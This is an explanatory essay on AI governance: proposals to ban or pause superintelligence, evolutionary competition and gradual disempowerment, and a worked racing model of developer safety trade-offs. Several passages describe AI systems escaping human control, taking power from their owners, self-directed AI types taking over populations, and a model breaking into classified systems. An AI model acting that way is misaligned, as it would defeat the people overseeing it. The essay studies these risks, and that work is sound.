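# Could humanity make a binding global choice about advanced AI, and where does competition lead without one?

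## What would it mean to choose the future of advanced AI instead of drifting into it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are programs that learn how to do a task from data or experience, while ordinary software follows steps a person wrote. Several companies are trying to build AI that matches and then surpasses people at all kinds of mental work. A growing number of scientists, politicians and employees of those companies think humanity should decide together whether to build it, when, and on what terms. Nobody has made that decision yet, and it isn't obvious who could.

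Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Neither term has a precise threshold. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that people differ far too much for there to be one "human level", and that an AI can be well ahead of people in arithmetic while lagging elsewhere. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, reserves "full" AGI for systems at or above the level of top experts in essentially everything. Such systems combine autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth) and intelligence (competence at the tasks). By contrast, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that brings in $100 billion for OpenAI, according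 to leaked documents that Aguirre mentions. Since September 2026, the US government has used "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #83*), but that usage is unrelated to the debate about superintelligence as defined above.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI, and specialised chips in data centres supply most of it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Training means adjusting billions or trillions of internal numbers until the system scores well on its tasks. In early 2025 Aguirre put the training of leading models at about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds, that would take around a billion years. Running a trained model also takes compute, and a model that uses more compute on a question often answers better. By Aguirre's estimate, OpenAI's o3 model probably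 used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on a single puzzle that a competent person solves in 10 to 100 seconds. A cap on training alone would still let developers increase capability by using more compute to run their models, so Aguirre wants caps on both.

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable models of its time. In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best openly downloadable models are Chinese and some months behind. The leading models work as agents, which means they take actions themselves, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had worked with the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics.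 The leading models' hacking ability has alarmed governments. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the head of the US National Security Agency said that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Whether today's models already amount to AGI depends on the definition used, but superintelligence does not exist yet.

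### What separates a choice from drift

When humanity drifts into advanced AI, each company decides what to train next and each government decides what to permit, but no one decides the combined result. Aguirre calls the present race an "implicit choice", which is fair as long as the emphasis is on "implicit". A choice in the full sense would require a body able to make it, a set of options that includes "not yet", and a way to make the decision hold afterwards. All three are currently in short supply.

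It matters who decides, because a single company can stop only itself. Several companies together might do better, but in the United States an agreement among them to slow down could break antitrust law, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has noted, and the Center for AI Safety describes a lawsuit that already accuses four developers of breaking it this way. Governments have more authority but haven't agreed to use it. In September 2026 Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, but a declaration without the United States does not bind the leading companies. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week, as Aguirre (2026) notes in *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*.

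"Not yet" has to be a live option because a body that can only answer yes is ratifying, not choosing. Days after Alpöge's announcement, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only open question is how to build it safely. (The reverse also follows. If governments really could stop, looked hard at the matter and decided to build, that would be a choice too, possibly a terrible one.)

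Ways of making a decision hold are usually divided into voluntary pledges and binding agreements, which create legal obligations for states. In September 2026, six US companies signed a White House accord on safety practices. All of its commitments are voluntary, so a signatory that fell behind a rival could drop them immediately.

Wang's position shows how these gaps reinforce one another. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, who noticed that Wang's warning did not suggest that Meta would slow down or stop, or that government should make it. This is roughly what drift would look like from inside, though it can also be read as hypocrisy, since a halt at Meta alone would remove one competitor and leave the others where they were. Social scientists call this a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for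 itself and all end up worse off than if they had coordinated.

### Four things that could be chosen

Calls for "a pause" or "a treaty" often run together proposals that would have quite different effects.

A ban forbids superintelligence and sets no date or test for lifting it. Writing for the nonprofit ControlAI, Andrea Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* for a ban that would leave other AI development alone. In September 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would impose such a ban and require the UK to champion an international agreement. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban along with a pause on advanced AI until federal safety rules exist.

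Any ban must define what it forbids, and the proposals differ on this more than their shared vocabulary suggests. Sobel's bill, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*, covers "a system that could disempower state authorities". This defines the system by the effect people fear, but nobody can safely test for that effect. Other campaigners define superintelligence by performance on cognitive tasks, which examiners can at least partly measure, but a system may reach the threshold well before or well after it becomes dangerous.

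A halt until conditions are met differs from a ban because its terms include a way to end it. It also differs from a pause of fixed length. In March 2023, an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories carried on. Had they stopped, the six months would have ended whether or not anyone had learned anything. A conditional halt requires the builders to show that continuing is safe, so it could last a year or forever, depending on whether they can.

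A speed limit, or pacing, lets development continue but slows it so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help with an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By 6 October there were 1,386 signatories (Diario TI, 2026, *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites*). The statement does not ask for a slowdown itself, but Team Human, a campaign led by YouTube creators, asks for one through international agreements in *Keep Humans in Control of AI*.

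Miotti thinks pacing misses the point because slower development still leads to superintelligence. That is right if the extra time produces nothing. But if researchers can use it to learn how to control such systems, or to find out that they can't, a speed limit also changes the odds of a good outcome. The disagreement is therefore about how fast safety research advances compared with capability, and whether anyone would act on a finding that such systems can't be controlled.

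In a jointly run project, states would pool money, chips and researchers to build advanced AI in one shared institution. CERN, the European physics laboratory to which the idea is sometimes compared, never had to stop anyone else from doing physics. A joint AI project would work only together with limits on everybody outside it, because otherwise it would be one more entrant in the race. It would also concentrate the most powerful technology in a single place, which makes it especially important who governs that place. The campaigns described above ask for limits, and a shared laboratory is not among their main demands.

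These options can be combined. A speed limit could become a halt if some warning sign appears, and a halt could end in a joint project. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has drafted an international agreement.

### Who is asking, and in what terms

Aguirre's essay is the fullest statement of the idea that building AGI is a choice. In its account, companies see a chance to capture a good part of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating labour, states fear that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage, and each participant believes it would be the best steward of the power. Aguirre thinks they would not get that power, because a system more capable than its owners, with goals of its own, would take power from them. The benefits people want, in medicine or science, could come instead from "Tool AI", systems designed not to combine high autonomy,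 broad generality and superhuman intelligence.

If that is so, then building AGI is a bad bargain that people keep making because they believe they have no alternative. In *The choice before us*, the closing chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre calls the supposed inevitability of AGI and superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate". As evidence, Aguirre cites the limits governments have set on nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. Governments could also count compute and cap it through the supply chain, because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Aguirre would add strict liability (responsibility for harm whether or not anyone was careless) for the most dangerous systems, and rules that grow stricter with risk.

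The slogan is a good one, but it combines two claims: that nothing in physics forces anyone to build AGI, and that people could in practice prevent it. Hardly anybody disputes the first. People who call AGI inevitable usually mean that no single actor can prevent it, and pointing out that humanity as a whole could refrain doesn't answer them. If anything does, it is the supply chain. Stopping together is a practical plan only if a few governments can control the chips, because no collective agent exists to make the choice for humanity. Aguirre concedes something close to this by naming political will as the key missing ingredient.

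Aguirre proposes a conditional halt, which humanity could lift later given strong safety guarantees and a real global dialogue. By September 2026, the demands had become more immediate. Aguirre wanted every country to license AI development, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt recursive self-improvement (AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same), and bar companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from its market. Each country could start on all of this without waiting for a treaty.

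The best-known collective demand is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that this "will be done safely and controllably". The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Stuart Russell, another prominent AI researcher who signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

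Published counts of the statement's signatories differ. The statement's website showed 71,390 in late July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. A list of open letters on the Future of Life Institute's main website gave 134,015 in both February and June. The lower figure is safer to use because it is more recent and comes from the page where people sign.

The scientific condition is stricter than it looks, because "will be done" safely is a prediction about whoever actually builds superintelligence. A consensus that it could be built safely in principle would not be enough. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, reproduced in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats both conditions but uses "can be done", which is much easier to meet. Neither text names a body to judge when scientists agree or specifies which public has to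 buy in.

The institute presented a poll of Americans alongside the launch. Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the launch release under its current website date, reports that 64% thought developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president at the time, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't support that, because someone who declines to endorse unregulated development may want modest rules or have no view. The 64% is the relevant number, and it is a clear majority, though in only one country.

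The Statement calls for waiting, but it leaves to others the deciding body and the enforcement that a choice also requires. This seems deliberate. Its preamble says it aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose the rush, meaning that each of them knows the others object, and knows that the others know it. People who would act only if others did need that common knowledge before they need a treaty text.

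Other groups want less. In October 2026 about 400 scientists, again including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting for AI capable of cyberattacks, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Such a body could exist without anyone agreeing to stop anything. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He regards the recent security incidents as engineering failures, not signs of an existential risk.

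### Three questions inside one

The case for a binding global choice needs three claims to be true, and they can fail separately.

The case for choosing depends on drift being dangerous. Some people think it is because they expect AI to escape control. Others make an evolutionary argument that competition rewards whatever wins, whether or not people want it. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejects the premise that superintelligence is coming and locates the danger in the people who control AI. On that view, a treaty against superintelligence would address the wrong danger.

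A binding agreement also has to be workable. Governments would need verification that gives them justified confidence the others are keeping the rules, and a way to respond to those that aren't. Above all, the United States and China would have to accept the agreement. "If we don't do it, China will" is a claim only about whether they would, and its truth doesn't depend on how dangerous superintelligence is.

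Finally, the agreement has to be better than the alternatives, which include voluntary slowing and carrying on as before. Proponents of rapid development expect it to cure diseases and end scarcity, and every year of delay would postpone whatever benefits prove real. More worryingly, an authority strong enough to stop AI development everywhere could use that power for other purposes, so someone could still prefer the race even if they accepted that it is dangerous and that a treaty would work.

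## Why might competition lead to a future that almost nobody wants?

People, companies and states all spend something on what they value for its own sake, whether that is leisure, art, care for the old or an unspoiled coastline. They could have reinvested those resources instead, and some do so more than others. Whoever spends less on such things grows faster, and the gap compounds. Given long enough, most of the world belongs to the actors who cared least about anything but growth, along with those who copied them to keep up. None of them needs to have wanted a world like that. (The worry that racing developers will skimp on safety concerns the next few years, and it stands or falls separately.)

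### How long it would take

Take two groups of equal size that can each earn 10% a year on whatever they reinvest. One reinvests everything. The other spends a fifth of its returns on things it enjoys, so it grows at 8%. Each year the ratio between them rises by a factor of 1.10/1.08, or about 1.0185, and the faster group holds 99% of the total after

ln 99 ÷ ln(1.10/1.08) ≈ 250 years.

Now suppose AI does most of the work, including building more AI and more factories, and returns rise to 100% a year. The second group still spends a fifth of its returns, so the two groups' wealth grows at 100% and 80% a year, and the split reaches 99 to 1 after about 44 years. Neither group has changed its saving habits, but higher returns mean that a shift that would have taken ten generations, leaving people plenty of time to notice and argue about it, now happens within one career.

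After 250 years of growing at 8% a year, the slower group is more than 200 million times richer than when it started. But it has lost its share of total wealth, and with that most of its say over how the world develops.

The example also assumes that both groups keep their habits for centuries, which human families and nations rarely do. AI systems might, because a copy of a program can be identical to the original. The example also assumes that spending on enjoyment brings no return. If rested, educated, trusting people work better, their extra output recovers some of that spending.

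Growth like this can't continue forever, either. The faster group would have to expand about 23-billion-fold in the first case and 13-trillion-fold in the second, and physical limits would probably stop it well before it got that large. Once growth stopped, a group could gain only by taking from others, so the result would depend more on force and law than on thrift.

### A change nobody chose

*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper Guive Assadi wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses the term "evolutionary future" for one that competition steers in a direction almost no one would have chosen, judged by what people wanted before the process began. People living at the end of it may well approve, because competition will have shaped their preferences too, as Assadi explains in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*. The term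 excludes a compromise that leaves everybody a little dissatisfied, and a world with competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as elections.

The main historical example is farming. Farmers get more food from a given piece of land than hunter-gatherers do, so farming societies grew larger, and when the two fought over land the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more disease. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history. Assadi objects that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity and nobody could have without a way to coordinate globally.

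The shift from foraging to farming is good evidence that competition can transform human life without anyone's consent. It is weaker evidence about what people wanted, since foragers left no written accounts. It also shows that a change nobody chose need not be bad in the end, because farming eventually supported the cities, science and medicine that most people now would be sorry to lose.

Assadi describes two ways in which competition could determine the far future. If technology eventually stops advancing, whichever practices are most competitive at that point could stay dominant indefinitely. Competition could also change what the dominant actors value, so that even if they later took control of events, they would no longer want what their predecessors wanted. Digital minds are the clearest candidates for this, because their owners could copy and edit them quickly and would keep the versions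 that worked hardest, perhaps because those versions enjoyed the work or feared failure more.

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that pay but that nobody wants. Separate states could coordinate strongly enough to do the same without one, as they did when they limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a slow-growing community could ignore its rivals. If an evolutionary future is bound to happen when all three are missing, its probability is at least

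P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

Someone who put these at 70%, 60% and 50% would have to accept at least a 21% chance of a future that almost nobody wants. Those figures are only an illustration, and Assadi declines to give any. The aim is to show that nobody can dismiss the possibility without being very confident that at least one of the three conditions will arrive. The argument is weakest where it assumes that humanity couldn't escape without any of the three. Assadi finds it difficult to see how it could, but that doesn't show that escape is impossible. The costs of living well might be tiny, or the differences in growth might keep reversing.

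AI could speed up the competition, but Assadi also suggests that AGI systems could help a civilisation keep its values. They need not age or die, they could use error correction to preserve complicated information, and their owners could reset them if their goals drifted. This would count as humanity choosing its future if some group of people had decided what goals to give the systems, though which people would decide is a separate question.

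A treaty on superintelligence would be a limited case of strong coordination. It would leave states competing over trade, territory and most technology, but it would have to hold for as long as they were tempted to break it. It could hold back the development most likely to turn the 250-year calculation into the 44-year one, which would leave more time to find a lasting arrangement.

### Bostrom's two dystopias, and the case for a singleton

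In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) imagines two scenarios for what competition might do to minds. Both involve uploading, a hypothetical technology for scanning a brain and running it as software.

In the first scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, uploaded people can hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their writing, and eventually to make decisions about their own lives. Some prefer to keep doing these things themselves, but this is less efficient, and over time they lose out to those who outsource everything. The economy grows richer and more intricate, but it may eventually contain no whole mind that is conscious, and so nobody who benefits from its enormous wealth.

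In the less strange All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario, workers stay conscious, but humour, love, games, art and friendship no longer help anyone to compete. Workers succeed instead through ceaseless, repetitive labour to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Neither is certain to happen. Abilities might work best when bundled into something like a human mind, as Bostrom acknowledges, and consciousness might be necessary for some kinds of work. Art and humour might also survive as advertisements, the way a peacock's tail advertises health. Bostrom doubts this because advanced minds could let an auditor inspect them directly, which would take fewer resources than showing off.

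Bostrom uses the two scenarios to challenge what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution can be trusted to keep going in good directions because it has done so up to now. He doesn't claim that either scenario will come true. He concludes that if evolution leads to dystopia by default, then only deliberate control over evolution could avoid it.

Bostrom considers two forms of control. The first is to prevent ruthless competitors from arising. Software can guard against random copying errors, but learning and growth could still produce such minds, and some people alive today would happily make thousands of copies of themselves and give up leisure if it helped them get ahead. The second is to change the incentives, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising the kinds of mind worth having. A single country could do this, but it would then grow more slowly than countries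 that didn't, and the same selection would start again between countries. A country that foresaw this might drop the policy early.

So Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could do it, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. With no outside competitor, it could give up some growth without falling behind anybody. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, adds that it could also end arms races, prevent a wasteful scramble for space, and stop one state or clique from using a technological lead to take everything. These are real attractions, and they explain why people who dislike concentrated power still take the idea seriously. (A bad singleton would have no rival to check it, which may be the best reason to refuse one.)

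A "singleton" can be less drastic than it sounds. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic and a dictatorship, but also a stable alliance of leading powers and even a moral code that its followers enforce on one another. Many of the arrangements that Assadi lists under strong coordination would qualify if they were durable enough. But such a broad definition makes the conclusion less informative, since "only a singleton can solve the problem" comes close to "only lasting global coordination can solve a problem of global coordination". That may well be true, but it gives no particular support to a world government. It also largely leaves out Assadi's third condition, a world where slower groups can simply defend themselves.

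### Institutions that no longer need people

Uploads and space fleets are a long way off, if they ever come. A nearer-term version of the argument requires only AI that does most jobs better and more cheaply than people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because they have always needed human labour, taxes, soldiers and cooperation. Nobody has yet seen how these institutions would treat people if they no longer needed those things from them.

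The fear is roughly that companies would hand work, and then decisions, to AI, because those that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to those that didn't. Wages, which have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, would shrink towards zero as a share of the total. People would then have less to spend, so businesses would have less reason to make what people want. Governments would get their revenue from AI profits and depend less on having educated, contented taxpayers. They would also depend less on police and soldiers who might refuse an order. Each government would have a reason to go along with this, since a state that kept people in charge of defence or economic planning might fall behind one that didn't.

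Even if no AI rebels and every system does exactly what its user asks, the combined result could drift away from what people want.

Governments could tax the AI companies and give everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues think this would leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. They compare this to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their populations. The comparison is only suggestive, since Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions can therefore outlast the state's dependence on its citizens, which helped to create them. It is much less clear whether they could outlast the end of nearly all paid work in many competing countries at once.

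The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay comfortable and may be richer than ever, but their influence shrinks, much like that of the slower group in the growth example. In the absolute case, AI outbids them for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to afford necessities. A small share of a huge economy could keep everyone fed, so the first case would lead to the second only if people lost their property or legal protection, or if prices for basic resources rose faster than their incomes.

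*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models whether competition among AI systems could protect people by making the systems bid for human cooperation. More competition wins people a larger share of what their cooperation is worth, but that worth falls to zero once AI no longer depends on them, however many AIs there are. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models what happens to aligned AI, meaning AI that acts as people intend, after human control ends. In this model, if even one fully self-directed type is present, it eventually takes over. Otherwise the population converges on the least aligned type that remains. People can prevent this by continuing to reward the aligned systems, but the first paper's model suggests that they may have little left to offer except property.

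Perhaps AI systems could do the enforcing. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) investigates which principles could survive long-run selection among AI agents, drawing an analogy with human groups that sustain altruism by punishing those who abuse it. The idea is promising, but someone would have to install the right principles before selection had gone far.

All of these are mathematical models, and their results depend on assumptions that nobody has been able to check at scale. There is also a little experimental evidence. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), researchers started each run with 20 language-model agents, each with slightly different written instructions, in a market for answers to arithmetic questions. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one that had a mutated copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. One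 market rewarded accuracy and another rewarded brevity. In a control version, the researchers copied instructions without regard to profit. The agents in the competitive markets developed undesirable traits that nobody had directly rewarded, even though they had no opportunity to scheme. This shows that blind selection can shape AI behaviour in ways nobody asked for, although a market for arithmetic answers is far simpler than a real economy.

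*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their place in society. Mass unemployment and political upheaval might disrupt the investment, chip supply and public tolerance that AI development needs, and the process could stall partway. But nobody would have planned such a stall, and a country that avoided the upheaval would have strong reasons to continue.

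### Does competition lead to the worst outcomes?

People sometimes make the stronger argument that unrestrained competition tends towards the worst possible future. This conflates three claims: that nobody chose the outcome, that it contains little of value, and that it is full of suffering.

The argument is strongest for the first. If growth rates differ persistently and nothing restrains the fastest growers, the world ends up in a state that no one chose.

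For an unchosen future to have little value, the things people care about must also be a disadvantage in competition, and the winners must not care about them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* discusses the related idea that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the value humanity could achieve. If so, an unchosen future would probably fall outside that range. But design and selection can produce things that would be very unlikely by chance. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because people designed them, and natural selection produced wings more than once because they helped with survival. Selection could also preserve love, beauty or consciousness if they keep helping with survival, but no one can yet say whether they will. Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be.

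A future full of suffering is even harder to derive from the argument. Making the world as miserable as possible would take resources, and an actor that spent them on misery would fall behind just as one that spent them on happiness would. Competition alone would remove both cruelty and kindness pursued for their own sake, but it might leave suffering as a by-product. Brian Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, notes that pain seems to help animals learn quickly, so productive digital minds might suffer too. If there were many such minds, that would be bad on a vast scale, though still far from the worst possible outcome.

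Extortion is an exception, because willingness to cause harm can itself be an advantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that only a group that doesn't care about human lives can credibly threaten to destroy them. If AI makes threats easier, such groups could have an advantage. Even so, an extortionist gains most when the victim gives in and nobody has to carry out the threat.

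Ending competition wouldn't end suffering. Tomasik expects a future without competition to be better on the whole, but a unified civilisation might still run painful simulations or build minds that learn through pain. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* gives a probability of about 70% that space colonisation by humans or their successors would cause more suffering than it reduces. This estimate leaves out happiness and covers futures under human control. It is one person's judgement about something nobody can measure. Still, it gives someone mainly concerned with suffering reason to ask what a global authority would do with its power, as well as whether it could stop the race.

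### Prosperity, patience and shelter

One objection is that competition has been rather good for people. Competing firms cut prices, and competing scientists discover things. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* that human kindness is itself a product of harsh evolutionary competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. Love, friendship and anger at cheats all have a competitive purpose, and competing AIs might develop something similar. Competition also doesn't always leave a single ruthless winner. Plankton, for example, compete fiercely in an ocean with few obvious niches, yet they remain very diverse.

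This is a serious objection to the claim that competition strips away everything good. But Millidge also lists what such cooperation requires, including roughly equal power, repeated dealings, and gains from trade. AIs might meet those conditions with one another, but people who had become much weaker than the AIs and had nothing to trade would not. Tomasik similarly distinguishes reciprocity among powerful agents, which will probably last, from compassion for the powerless, which may not. Much of the historical record fits this. Competition between states helped ordinary people because states needed educated workers and willing soldiers, and so had reasons to build schools and extend political rights.

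The last two centuries may also be a poor guide to the future. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. Humans reproduce slowly, but software can be copied quickly. Bostrom imagines a population of uploads that doubles in days, which no economy could match, so income per mind would fall towards subsistence unless somebody limited the copying. The economist Robin Hanson calls the present the "dreamtime", a period when people are rich enough to believe and do many things that don't help them survive. Assadi adds that technology has recently changed too fast for competition to eliminate habits that put people at a disadvantage. If progress slowed, competition could start eliminating them again.

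Whether competition leads to a future that almost nobody wants depends partly on who selects which AI systems survive. At the moment people do, and they mostly keep the useful ones. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that today's language models have absorbed many human values and that the danger comes from AI agents selected for their ability to grow and reproduce independently. If that is right, a rule against self-replicating AI would remove much of the risk without ending competition between companies. It would do less to prevent gradual disempowerment, in which people keep choosing the systems that replace them.

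Patience is another way to avoid this outcome. In an argument that Tomasik quotes and examines, the AI researcher Paul Christiano says that anyone who cares about the far future has a reason to gather resources now, whatever they plan to do with them later. In the growth example, the second group could stop spending, grow at 10% like its rival, and enjoy itself later. Selection would then favour patient people, who can also be kind.

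That is probably the strongest objection, because it challenges the assumption that good values must slow down whoever holds them, but it has gaps. Someone has to keep the same values through a very long period of acting as if they didn't matter. Tomasik doubts that concern for the far future brings much advantage over shrewd, self-interested rivals, who can also plan ahead, and he expects altruism to survive as a minority preference. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a paper written in reply to Christiano, questions whether people with good values would make the future go well even if they gained outsized influence. A patient group also can't match a rival that wants only growth, because the rival would burn almost anything for a slight gain in speed, while the patient group has to save something worth enjoying.

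The patient group also needs to know when it can safely stop competing, which depends on whether it can defend itself. Assadi gives the example of the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, who kept their way of life as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that none can attack another. A community that had kept up with its competitors until then could spend its resources as it pleased.

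Even perfect shelter from competition wouldn't satisfy everyone. Bostrom distinguishes extinction from surviving with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth, but he regards the second as a disaster too, because others use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. People who mainly want their own community to go on living decently may reasonably disagree, since 1% of an enormously larger economy could be plenty. But they would have to be able to keep that share, and a country that stayed out of an AI boom might soon face neighbours many times its size. It is unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

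## Does a race make AI developers take more risk?

A race between developers could go wrong within a few years, whereas selection of the kind described above usually takes decades, even when growth is very fast. Safety work takes time, so a company that skips some of it may finish first, and its rivals may then skip some too, even if all of them would prefer to go slowly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this. Some of its results are not obvious, and at least one leading developer has since published a policy that closely resembles the model.

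### The model

In a simple model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, set by chance, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to that team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' precautions don't affect this probability, because those teams don't build an AI.

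A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − e. Here e stands for enmity, meaning how much the team minds a rival's victory. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins. At e = 1 a rival's perfectly safe success is as bad for it as a disaster. (Armstrong and his co-authors leave out enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer catastrophe to losing.)

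Now suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and call the leader's advantage over the runner-up Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile whenever

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

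So the leader can't afford more safety than Δ/e. It has no reason to choose less either, because once it is winning, extra risk gains it nothing. The result is

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can gain by changing only its own choice. At enmity 1, a leader ahead by 0.1 takes a tenth of full precautions and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. The leader would like to be more careful, but then the runner-up would overtake it by taking fewer precautions.

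If teams' capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best and second-best of n teams is 1/(n + 1). With two teams the gap averages 1/3, so at enmity 1 the winner's safety also averages 1/3 and the overall chance of disaster is 2/3. With five teams the gap averages 1/6 and the chance of disaster rises to 5/6.

At enmity 0.5 the cap on safety starts to matter. A leader that is ahead by 0.5 or more can be completely safe, which happens in a quarter of two-team races. In the rest, its safety is 2Δ. Small gaps are more common than large ones (the probability density of the gap is 2(1 − Δ)), so the total risk is

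∫₀^0.5 (1 − 2Δ) × 2(1 − Δ) dΔ = 5/12, or about 0.42.

The general formula that Armstrong and colleagues derive gives the same three figures.

Widening the range of capabilities makes skill matter more compared with corner-cutting. If capabilities run from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the typical gap between teams doubles, and the risk for two teams at enmity 1 drops from 0.67 to 0.42, the same drop as from halving enmity. When skill hardly matters, the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions.

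The 2/3 figure is not a forecast. A team with no rivals would choose s = 1, so in the model the race causes all of the danger. This assumes that any team willing to go slowly can make its AI completely safe. If nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe at any speed, some danger would remain without a race, and the model omits it. Some safety work also improves the product, so it need not make a company fall behind. The model is useful for the direction of its effects, since more rivals, more enmity and a smaller lead each make a fully informed race more dangerous.

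### Why knowing less can be safer

The same method gives the risk when teams know less about one another. Capabilities again run from 0 to 1.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

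When no team has any information, all teams are in the same position and choose the same s, so each wins one race in n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε, and winning is worth s × e more to it than watching a rival win. But it also adds ε of disaster risk to the 1/n of races it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when s × e = 1/n, so s = 1/(en), again with a cap of 1. Two teams take half of full precautions at enmity 1 and full precautions at enmity 0.5.

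A team that doesn't know its position in the race chooses its precautions for the average race, while teams that do know respond to the race they are in. Close races are common. With two teams, the gap between them is below 0.3 about half the time, and at enmity 1 the winner's safety in those races is also below 0.3.

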